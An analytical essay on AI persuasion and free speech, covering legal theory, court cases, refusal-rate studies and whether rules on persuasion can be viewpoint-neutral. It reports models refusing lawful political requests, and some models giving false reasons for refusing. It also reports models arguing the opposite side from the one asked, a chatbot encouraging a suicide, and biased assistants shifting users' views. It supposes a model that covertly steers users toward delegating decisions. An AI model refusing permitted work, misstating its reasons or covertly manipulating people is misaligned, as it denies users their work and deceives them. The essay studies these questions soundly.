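The candidate is also a listener, because she reads what the model suggests. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media on society. Some of them had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that was biased for or against social media. Its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. This matters especially if, as the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues, free speech deserves protection partly because people work out what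 they think by putting it into words. A hidden slant in the assistant interferes with that process. Concern for the candidate's own thinking is therefore a reason to limit what the model pushes unprompted, but not the arguments she asks it to write.

### A listener who asks for persuasion

When someone who eats meat asks a model for the strongest case for giving it up, nobody has much of a speaker's interest in the answer. The developer probably has no view on eating meat that it wants to express, though it might describe the answer as its own speech.

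The listener's interest, on the other hand, is about as strong as it can be. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested that people forced to choose between expressing their own views on a question and hearing everyone else's would choose to listen. This listener knows what the model is trying to do, can stop at any time and can look for objections afterwards. A refusal would amount to screening arguments for an adult who has asked to hear them. Scanlon's 1972 theory was aimed at that kind of screening, though it concerned screening by a state.

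But someone who asks for a strong case has not agreed to be deceived, and may not notice the deception, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories suggest. A requirement to stick to accurate claims therefore serves the person who asked. Norton, in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), points out that American law already imposes duties of honesty on sellers and on professionals such as doctors, for the sake of their customers and patients. She concludes that free speech law can serve listeners by regulating speech as well as by protecting it.

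A request also carries less weight when the person making it is in no state to judge the answer. Sunstein cites a report that a chatbot encouraged a man to go through with a plan to kill himself. Respect for a listener's judgement is no reason to protect that encouragement, even if he began the conversation.

### A chatbot that an operator uses on others

Suppose a political party sets up a chatbot to message undecided voters. The party is the speaker, and it has the same interest in winning votes as when it sends out canvassers. Some voters will want to hear from it. If the chatbot discloses that it represents the party and its arguments are honest, a ban would burden both the party and those voters, and the free-speech objection applies almost in full.

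If the chatbot pretends to be a neighbour, the party gains and the voters lose, because people use the source of a message to judge how far to believe it. Norton argues that hiding the source generally helps speakers and harms listeners, with exceptions such as whistle-blowers who reasonably fear retaliation. She would let the government require disclosure that a message came from a machine. She notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure rules for campaign speech, which it otherwise resists regulating.

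The party's legitimate interest also doesn't extend to every method that works. A chatbot could keep a lonely voter talking until he was too tired to think, or threaten to end a friendship it had built with him over months. On Solum's theory, the party's freedom of speech wouldn't cover these methods. Strauss's principle would also be a poor defence, because it is justified by the voter's autonomy, which these methods undermine.

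Listeners' interests don't settle every case, however, because listeners disagree. Norton gives the example of online trolling, which some people enjoy because it upsets others. A party's supporters may want the chatbot to send aggressive messages that most recipients would want stopped. Deciding whose interest counts is also a political judgement, and a developer that claims to act for "the listener" can easily hide that it has made one.

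### A model with aims of its own

In the last case, a model used for everyday advice gradually steers people towards letting AI systems make more of their decisions, though no user, operator or developer told it to. It might do this in millions of conversations about mortgages and holidays.

It is hard to identify a speaker in this case. According to Putnam's *Freedom of Self-Expression*, theorists almost unanimously assume that exercising freedom of expression requires an intention to communicate, and both Scanlon and Raz defined it that way. Attributing such an intention to the model wouldn't be enough to give it a right to speak. Sunstein doubts that today's AI has free speech rights of its own, any more than a toaster or a radio does. The developer could claim the output as its own speech, but that would be strange if the developer didn't choose the message and would have removed it on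 finding out. The free-speech objection is usually made on behalf of advocates, and no one is advocating the message in this case.

Restricting a machine's speech may still harm its listeners. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, whom Norton discusses, argue that a robot's lack of intentions is irrelevant as long as the person receiving its speech finds it meaningful and potentially useful. Sunstein calls it an "abhorrent conclusion" that governments could regulate AI speech however they liked because no human is speaking. Mill's argument also applies when the speaker isn't human. If the model has found a good reason for people to delegate more decisions, the reason is as good as it would be in a philosopher's book.

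However, this interest is in having access to the argument, and a developer can satisfy it while still restricting the model. It could publish the argument or let users ask for it, but stop the model from pursuing the aim in conversations about something else. People who want advice on a mortgage gain nothing from a hidden attempt to change how they make decisions. Because the attempt is hidden, they also can't allow for the speaker's motives as they would with a salesman.

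The objection is therefore weakest here, but it doesn't disappear, because developers would have to decide which influences count as unintended aims. Cheong argues that a model can manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example through biases in its training data. On such a broad view, many ordinary political leanings might qualify. Suppose a model tends to mention animal suffering when people ask for chicken recipes. Training this out would change what a very large number of people hear about farming, even though it would silence no one. A company could remove any opinion it disliked by describing it as a fault in the model. This danger to listeners would exist even if models were no more persuasive than an ordinary article.

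### Answering machines with more speech

Defenders of free speech often say that the remedy for a bad argument is a better one. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the classic version in 1927: if there is time for discussion, the remedy is more speech, not enforced silence. This works only if opponents can find out what someone has said and reply to the same people. Both are much harder when a model talks privately with millions of people.

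Rivals and reporters see a campaign's television advertisements, but a chatbot could promise farmers higher subsidies and taxpayers lower ones without either group hearing what it had told the other. Mill thought that a clash of opinions does most good to the calm bystander, and a private conversation has no bystanders. Canvassers also talk to people in private, but a campaign would need many of them to cooperate to make contradictory promises on a large scale, and one of them might tell a journalist.

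A million ten-minute conversations would also take one person about 83 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. An AI operator could hold them all in a day or two, but volunteers answering each one in person would still need 83 years of work, and people might not listen to them. Norton quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observes that listeners' attention has become scarce while speech has become easy to produce, so people can use a flood of speech to drown out others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government Counterspeech* also says that falsehoods on social media spread faster than anyone can remove or counter them.

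The traditional arguments may have assumed that speech was slow and expensive. A lecture handout from the UCLA School of Law asks how far free speech doctrines depend on outdated ideas about natural limits on distribution and influence. It also cautions that officials may still be unable to regulate new media without discriminating or suppressing speech improperly. If counter-speech failed, one argument against regulation would be weaker, but the argument from distrust of regulators would be unaffected.

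The most promising reply is that people can use rival models to rebut persuasion. If one model can persuade people for almost no money, another can rebut it for just as little, without 83 years of volunteer work. The experiments in which models talked people out of conspiracy theories show that rebuttal by a model can work. A voter who receives a suspicious message can paste it into a different model and ask what is wrong with it. Campaigners with little money could also answer opponents who used to outspend them.

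For this to work, the voter has to suspect that something needs checking, and people who have been talking happily to a chatbot for weeks may not. Mowshowitz's worry about persuaded people who no longer want a remedy also applies here. A rival's model also can't join the conversation, because the operator decides who takes part. If the first model has aims of its own, the second may have the same slant, particularly if it comes from the same company or learned from similar data. The user may then become more confident for no good reason, because both opinions have the same source.

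These problems damage Mill's defence more than Scanlon's. If private machine persuasion usually went unanswered, discussion would be a worse way of finding the truth, and Mill's case for tolerating such persuasion would be weaker. Scanlon's 1972 argument doesn't depend on anyone replying, because he holds that people are entitled to make up their own minds even after hearing only one side.

Weak counter-speech is also a poor reason to make all models less persuasive. Such a policy would weaken the models that voters and campaigners use to answer propaganda, but would not affect a propagandist running a model without safeguards.

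## Free speech law and the power of private developers

Scanlon's 1972 theory concerned what a state may do to speakers, and the First Amendment similarly bars the government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. If Google trains a model to refuse to write political propaganda, a user who asks for it has no constitutional claim against the company. The Constitution would probably help Google in court, since the company may be exercising its own First Amendment right to decide what not to say. A critic who calls the refusal censorship is therefore making a moral or political argument.

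### What the courts have decided

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. A majority of the justices explained that choosing and arranging material for a collection is expressive, even when other people wrote the material. The Court had earlier applied this principle to newspapers, cable operators and the organisers of a parade. Under this principle, a government can't override a platform's choices just to get a different balance of views.

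In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concedes that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the result. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined whether the laws were unconstitutional in most of their applications, and it added the explanation to guide them. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

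A federal judge took up that doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company that ran it. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

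The company had compared its chatbot to other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had to explain how the chatbot resembled those media, and had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". But she also found that users have a right to receive the output and that the company could rely on that right in its defence, according to an AP report republished by the Free Speech Center. The ruling left the constitutional question open and let the lawsuit continue, and the case later settled.

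Other courts have not settled the matter either. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts Conway's scepticism with a Georgia state court's suggestion that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. Barthold complains that a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court also relied on Barrett's opinion in 2025 social media cases, although she had only raised questions.

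None of these cases involved a developer refusing to write something. A refusal policy is closer to the facts of *Moody* than the conversations in *Garcia* were. Staff who write a rule against drafting covert propaganda and train a model to follow it have clearly made a choice about content, however one regards the sentences the model composes itself.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

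Whether a model's answers count as protected speech matters most when a government wants to control them, for example by capping how persuasive a model may be on political subjects. If the answers are fully protected, courts would normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail that test.

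Barthold's first argument for protection is based on the listener's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold asks how Americans could have a right to receive that propaganda but not a chatbot's answers. He also argues that a government can't avoid this right by regulating the developer. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to make a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.

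Barthold's second argument is that developers are editors who select training data, decide what behaviour to reward and build in refusals. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed it. He takes this as evidence that everyone recognises a company's choices in what its model produces. He thinks Barrett's test is unworkable because human control comes in endless degrees. The First Amendment undoubtedly protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though he didn't know where each drop of paint would land.

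Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks looking for a human speaker is a distraction. Courts already protect recipes, drug prices, computer code and the scenes that a player's actions generate in a video game. They also protect flag burning, which contains no words, so he finds it strange that words written in answer to a question might not be protected. A patient who asks about a diagnosis loses something when a law blocks the answer, whoever the speaker is. Lyons claims protection only for "many" outputs, and accepts that governments may regulate them if courts weigh the effect on speech.

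The best case against protection is *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no constitutional rights, and the user asked because they didn't know the answer. The developer built the system to say almost anything, so most of what it says concerns subjects the developer knows nothing about, and the developer would reject some of it. Salib compares developers to parents, who influence what their children say but don't speak through them. The company can't be the speaker either, because its speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

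Salib would still limit how governments regulate AI output. He would treat it as something people listen to or use as a tool for their own speech, and courts protect listening and tools, though with less demanding tests. He takes this position for safety reasons. Laws against AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks have to limit what models output, and he fears that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike down the most effective ones.

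The argument from editing is convincing for a developer's deliberate choices, but much less convincing for a sentence that nobody foresaw. Barthold answers with the parade case, in which the Constitution protected the organisers even though they let almost anyone march and didn't edit the marchers' messages. But the organisers could see who was marching, while a developer can't review millions of private conversations in advance.

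Salib and his opponents both accept that people have an interest in hearing what machines produce, but they disagree about how much weight it has. Precedent supports both sides. In *Lamont*, the listener won even though the speaker was abroad and the only burden was returning a postcard. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court recognised that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but still let the government keep him out of the country. *Lamont* seems the better guide to a law against political persuasion by chatbots, because the government was targeting the political content itself, whereas *Kleindienst* also involved control of the border.

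Barthold's argument is weakest on the most serious safety concern. He considers the possibility that AI will have enormous influence over what people think, and replies that Americans should trust themselves to judge it, as the Supreme Court eventually trusted them to judge Marxism. He discusses superhuman AI that wants to manipulate people only in a footnote, where he calls the concern too speculative to know what to do with. That concern is close to the danger OpenAI's old Critical level described, and a right to judge ideas for oneself does little to address it, because such an AI could defeat people's judgement.

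Salib's position is also awkward for critics of persuasion policies. Suppose a state required developers to help every lawful political campaign equally. If developers are editors, that law would probably fail for the same reason as the rules in *Moody*. On Salib's view, it would be more likely to survive. The legal theory that gives AI output the most protection from governments therefore also gives developers the most freedom to refuse to help a campaign.

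### The objection as an argument about private power

In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that American courts arrived at this position gradually. In Mei's account, the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. Mei thinks current law protects AI-generated content but has no good way to deal with concentrated power over communication. Someone can agree with Barthold about the Constitution and still object to that power.

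Concern about private developers' power begins with how many people depend on a few suppliers. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. Before the 2026 midterms, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, cited a survey in which about one in five American voters had asked a chatbot about elections and politics. Its 2025 report, by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, covered the leading chatbots in the United States, France and China with only eight companies.

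A developer's mistake also reaches all of a model's users at once. If an update makes a model treat leaflets about a rent strike as incitement, it will refuse tenants in every city on the same day. The refusal will also appear in writing tools and office assistants that other companies have built on the model and put their own names on. By contrast, a writer whose letter is wrongly rejected by a newspaper editor can send it to another paper, whose editor may see it differently.

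For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. It sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

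The board used a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be training data, deliberate rules or both. Some models gave false reasons for refusing. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about a leader in a freer country. A user who got such an answer could not tell that the policy didn't exist.

The complaint that users have no appeal is only partly right. The Future of Free Speech found that several companies explain refusals and let users appeal the loss of their accounts. But that appeal doesn't help a user who still has an account when the model refuses to write their leaflet.

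### How often models refuse

The Future of Free Speech compared what companies' rules allow with what their models would write. It tested eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025, sending each one 64 requests. All the requests were lawful and concerned disputed questions, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. In 24 requests, the researchers asked for the arguments that supporters of a position would give, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting it. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

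| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All requests accepted | Same company in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
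| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

The most relevant finding for persuasion is the gap between requests for arguments and requests for posts. Claude Sonnet 4 would set out the arguments for every position, but it refused 17 of the 40 requests for posts. The information was available either way, so the model withheld only help with advocacy. This is roughly what one would expect if companies treated persuasion itself as suspect, though the study can't show why the models refused.

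The sample was small, and the researchers agreed on the topics among themselves. They sent each request once, in English, without follow-up. Companies have since replaced these models, and the rise in acceptance since 2024 suggests the percentages go out of date quickly.

The written rules did worse. The researchers judged them by the standard that international human rights law sets for states, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Seven of the eight companies had rules against disinformation, but none of the seven both defined disinformation and named the harm its rule was supposed to prevent. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not define the term. xAI had no such rule and only asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of its model's output.

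A model can also fail to do what a user asked without refusing. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and told four models to argue both "yes" and "no". No model refused anything. But when asked for a social media post arguing "no", OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. For example, GPT-4o wrote a post defending academic freedom when asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe it. Greene and Shapiro warn that users may not realise this is happening. Most people would probably notice a post that argued for the wrong side, but a weak argument for the right side would be much harder to spot.

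The Future of Free Speech accepts that companies need safeguards, and asks for rules that are clearly defined and proportionate. So even an organisation devoted to free speech doesn't go as far as the objection's last premise, that developers should not have the power to police content at all.

### Whether a developer can abstain

One reason to stop short is that developers may be unable to give up the power. A model learns how to argue from text its developer selects. People then score its answers, and their ideas of a helpful or harmful reply affect how it writes about subjects such as taxes and abortion. A company that never wrote a rule about persuasion would still influence how persuasive its model is, and for which causes.

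This means developers can't meet a demand to have no influence on political persuasion, but they can meet a more modest one. A town council inevitably affects protest marches by deciding where the streets go, but it can avoid closing a street to one party's march. Similarly, a developer has to train a model on some selection of text, but it can avoid refusing a request for a lawful leaflet because of the cause the leaflet supports. It can also tell users when it has restricted something, which it can't do for the unplanned effects of training.

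The reply that a model was never neutral also doesn't show that a new rule is harmless. If training gives developers influence they can't avoid, that is a reason to be more careful about the influence they can avoid.

### Switching to another model

Cato responded to concerns about private power by arguing that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. The refusal figures partly support this. Anyone who couldn't get a Facebook post from Claude Sonnet 4 could have got it from Grok 4, which accepted all forty requests. Competition may also help explain why Anthropic and Google roughly doubled their acceptance rates in eighteen months.

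But switching models helps only to the extent that they refuse different requests. GPT-5 refused 13 of the 40 posts and Claude refused 17. If the refusals had been unrelated, both models would have refused about 14% of the posts (13/40 × 17/40). If the same controversial topics caused the refusals, the overlap could have been as high as 13 posts, or about a third. The Oversight Board's results suggest that several companies can share blind spots. A Thai exile who wants a flyer against the king might be refused by one model after another.

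Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users more freedom from developers' control because no one else can update or withdraw a user's copy. Users with enough skill can also retrain them to refuse less. As supplied, though, they may be no less restrictive than other models. Three of the eight models in the study were open-weight, and two of those, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, were the only models that refused even to set out arguments. All of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

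People also can't switch away from a model they didn't choose. Employees use the assistant their employer bought, and someone writing a complaint in another company's app may not know which model it uses. Switching is therefore a good remedy for campaigners, who have a reason to compare models and will notice a poor draft. It does much less for people who occasionally ask a chatbot a political question and accept the answer.

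### The comparison with publishers

Newspapers have long decided which opinions to print, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required them to publish replies from candidates they had criticised. Defenders of developers can say that a chatbot company deserves the same freedom. A magazine may turn down an essay it finds manipulative, and it seems odd to forbid a developer to do the same.

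The comparison fits best when the model answers in its own voice, since readers will associate the answer with the company. It fits much less well when someone asks for help with their own speech. The council candidate with notes for a speech against a bypass is using the model more as she would use a word processor, and isn't asking OpenAI to publish anything. People would be alarmed by a word processor that stopped working when she criticised the mayor. A human speechwriter may refuse her, but she would still have thousands of others to ask.

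American law once accepted that scarcity could justify limits on editors. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that broadcasters give balanced coverage, reasoning that radio frequencies were scarce. Barthold thinks this reasoning was wrong even then, and says the Court has since turned against it. The scarcity argument would be difficult to revive for chatbots. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but there is no physical limit on how many companies can do it, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

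The history of publishing shows that private selection is compatible with a free society when there are many selectors with different tastes. That history supports developers as long as their models differ, but it would no longer do so if they all adopted the same persuasion policy, for instance through an industry standard or at a government's request.

### When a government requires or presses for the policing

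A developer's own policy of refusing to write persuasive political material raises no constitutional question, but a law requiring that refusal would be government action subject to the First Amendment. The law would be content-based, meaning that it depends on the subject or message of speech, and on either Barthold's or Lyons's account, courts should be very suspicious of it. Developers could challenge it, and so could users who wanted the writing.

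Officials can also pressure companies to suppress speech without passing a law, a practice lawyers call jawboning. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Persuasion is often hard to distinguish from a threat, particularly when the official has power over the company.

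In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand explanations after some chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, placed Donald Trump last. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. But a ranking like that is an opinion, and a company that changed its model to avoid another letter would be letting an official change a political judgement. State legislators have also considered criminal penalties. In early 2026 FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, was tracking bills in fourteen states that would criminalise AI depictions of politicians in some form.

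The federal government has used its power as a customer to demand neutrality from language models. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 for putting these requirements into contracts. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it covers only models that the government uses, and a government can decide how to express itself. He has no doubt that the same order applied to all models would be unconstitutional. In practice, the order could also affect models the public uses, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than to keep a separate one for federal agencies.

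In July 2026 the federal government moved beyond rules for its own purchases. The FTC (2026), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a company could be guilty of deception if it distorted a model's output for ideological ends without disclosing it. Trump had asked for a statement on the subject in an executive order the previous December (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law as the agency reads it. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the statement appears to still be a proposal.

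The proposal is partly reasonable. If a developer advertised its model as even-handed but secretly trained it to write weaker speeches for one party, it would be deceiving its customers. The FTC could establish that by comparing what the company promised with what it did, without deciding which party was right. A developer that announced a rule against covert propaganda would have a good defence against a charge of deception.

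Because the FTC presents the problem as the suppression of accuracy, it would have to decide which answers are accurate. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, and others objected that this would make the agency an arbiter of AI output and require it to judge viewpoints. They also warned that such a vague statement would invite jawboning (informal government pressure), because a developer could never be sure which answers might bring an investigation. Congress reduced the agency's powers after an earlier attempt to regulate persuasion, a 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

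Government pressure makes the worry about private power more serious, because an official who wants to change what millions of people read needs to pressure only a few companies. It also gives developers a practical reason to keep their persuasion rules narrow. Irene Khan, as UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that companies can resist governments more easily if their rules follow human rights standards. If a minister complains about an opponent's leaflet, a company that forbids "harmful persuasion" will struggle to explain why the leaflet is allowed. A company that forbids only specific acts, such as impersonating election officials, can answer that the leaflet does none of these things. Users would still need to know when a minister had complained, and The Future of Free Speech found that most developers disclose little about such requests.

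## What viewpoint neutrality requires of a rule on persuasion

President Trump's 2025 order requires the AI models that federal agencies use to be neutral, and people who distrust AI companies want any rule about persuasion to be neutral too. But "neutral" can mean at least three things, and many rules are neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Wording, purpose and effects

A rule is neutral in its wording if it treats the sides alike, and the test is whether the rule stays the same when the sides are swapped. "No arguments for higher taxes" fails this test because it becomes "no arguments for lower taxes", while "no forged documents in arguments about taxes" stays the same. Both rules are content-based, but only the first is also viewpoint-based.

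A rule is neutral in its purpose if the reasons for it don't depend on which side is right or should win. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) quote the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that neutrality may mean that a state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive view of life over another. They think the same idea applies to AI developers. A useful check is to ask whether the developer would have adopted the rule if it had hurt the other side instead. A neutrally worded rule may not have a neutral purpose. For example, a company that disliked a party whose volunteers rely on text messages could ban all political text messages.

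A rule is neutral in its effects if it burdens the sides about equally. This is much harder to achieve, and American courts generally don't require it. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a law doesn't become content-based just because it affects speech on some subjects more than others. But a critic of private power may care about effects more than a court does, since fair wording would matter little to a party that lost an election because of a company's rule.

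### Five sample rules

| Rule | Wording | Purpose | Likely effects on the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments for abortion bans | Not neutral | Almost certainly not neutral | Only opponents of abortion lose help |
| No political persuasion at all | Neutral | Can be neutral | Favours incumbents and campaigns that can pay human staff |
| No appeals to fear | Neutral | Can be neutral | Hurts whichever side is warning of a danger |
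| No false claims | Neutral | Can be neutral | Hurts whichever side's drafts contain more false claims |
| No messages aimed at a demographic group | Neutral | Can be neutral | Hurts campaigns that depend on particular groups |

A developer that adopted the rule about abortion bans to protect women's health, not to help a party, would still be relying on one side being right, because whether bans harm women is part of the dispute. Forbidding arguments for abortion rights as well would make the wording neutral, and would turn the rule into a small version of the ban on all political persuasion.

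That ban could favour incumbents, even though it looks like the safest choice for a company that wants to stay out of politics. Suppose an incumbent's paid staff can write 200 personal letters to voters a week, and a challenger's volunteers can write 20. If a model lets each campaign write another 500, the incumbent's advantage falls from ten to one to about 1.3 to one, and a ban would restore the original ratio. These numbers are invented, and a rich campaign might get more out of AI than a poor one, in which case the ban would help the challenger. But a challenger usually has more persuading to do, because voters already know the incumbent. Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that taking no action implicitly favours the stronger side.

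The developer could reply that its ban only leaves the campaigns where they were before chatbots existed. That is true, and it exposes a problem with neutrality of effects, which depends on what the rule is compared with. The ban changes nothing compared with a world without AI, but it takes more from the challenger compared with a world where everyone can use AI freely. I don't see a neutral way to choose between these comparisons.

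The word "political" is also hard to apply neutrally. An oil company's advertisement about its cleaner fuels may pass as ordinary marketing, while an environmental group's reply to it counts as political.

A ban on appeals to fear affects different sides on different issues. People who want tighter borders often warn about crime, and people who want faster cuts in emissions warn about floods. Over many issues the effects might roughly cancel out, but they won't in an election that is mostly about one issue. The rule also leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. Staff who worry about floods may sincerely see a flood warning as information and a crime warning as scaremongering.

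Targeting, which means shaping a message for a particular person or group, raises a similar difficulty. A rule against it would restrict a campaign for Somali-speaking tenants, which has to address them specifically, more than a party with broad support, which can send everyone the same leaflet. There are still good reasons to worry about targeting, and OpenAI has a rule on targeted political messages.

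The ban on false claims is the one of the five for which there is good evidence of unequal effects, even though it should be the easiest to defend, since hardly anyone campaigns for a right to make false claims.

### What happened when models argued for candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100 and used a similar scale to rate their chance of voting. They then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. In the standard Canadian and Polish versions, the researchers gave the model each person's ratings and the issue they cared about most, and told it to be respectful and fact-based. According to Nature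 Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Afterwards they said again how they would vote.

The table compares people whose model argued for a candidate with people whose model argued for the opponent. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two sides' claims, on a 0-to-100 scale. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the conversation.

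| Election | Gain in stated votes for the candidate further left | Gain for the candidate further right | How much less accurate the claims for the right-leaning candidate were |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 percentage points (Harris) | 2.2 points (Trump) | 22.5 points |
| Canada | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) | about 2 |
| Poland | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) | about 6 |

These are intentions that people stated right after a conversation, so they probably overstate what would happen on election day. Still, the models could move voters in both directions. In the United States, they mostly changed the preferences of people who had opposed the candidate, and made existing supporters more likely to vote.

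The researchers used an AI system with web access, from the search company Perplexity, to rate the accuracy of the models' messages. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump model was least accurate in its opening message and improved as the conversation went on. The researchers then had twelve other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. Claims for Trump were again less accurate, by about 49 points on average.

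Two tests together make it unlikely that bias in the checker explains a gap of 22 points. Lin and colleagues first had it rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. They then showed 80 of its verdicts on the models' statements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people saw each verdict before judging it and may have deferred to it.

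The claims for Trump may have been less accurate because of the text the models learned from. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". If that text contains more false claims in favour of one candidate, a model may repeat them when someone tells it to argue for him. Fisher and colleagues likewise note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. These results do not show that arguments for the right are generally less accurate. The gap was about ten times smaller in Canada than in the United States, and in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sides. Much of the American gap may have to do with Trump himself and what people have written about him.

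A rule about style could also have had unequal effects. In Canada, the researchers told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Poilievre model then raised people's stated intention to vote for him by 2.5 points over the conversation, instead of 7.2. The researchers found no clear drop in the pro-Carney model's effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

### Whether a ban on falsehood would be biased

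If a developer blocks political drafts that contain a false claim, and its models behave like the ones in the American experiment, it will block more drafts for Trump than for Harris. Someone who calls this biased can point out that the users may have done nothing wrong. A Trump supporter might ask for an honest leaflet, but the developer's own model puts in a false statistic and the developer's filter then blocks the result. A Harris supporter who makes the same request is more likely to get a leaflet.

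I think this is a good objection to blocking, but not to requiring accuracy. The models could argue accurately for Trump. One paragraph against a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains scored 95 out of 100 for accuracy. A developer could therefore correct the leaflet instead of refusing to supply it, and both supporters would get what they asked for. The corrected leaflet needn't be less effective. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

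Some users will still want the false statistic, and they may be more common on one side. A defender of the rule can say that this kind of inequality doesn't matter, just as a ban on doping isn't unfair to a team because it affects that team more. To equalise the effects, the developer would have to let one side lie more or stop the other from saying true things. Either policy would treat people differently because of their side, so it would pass the test of effects but fail the tests of wording and purpose.

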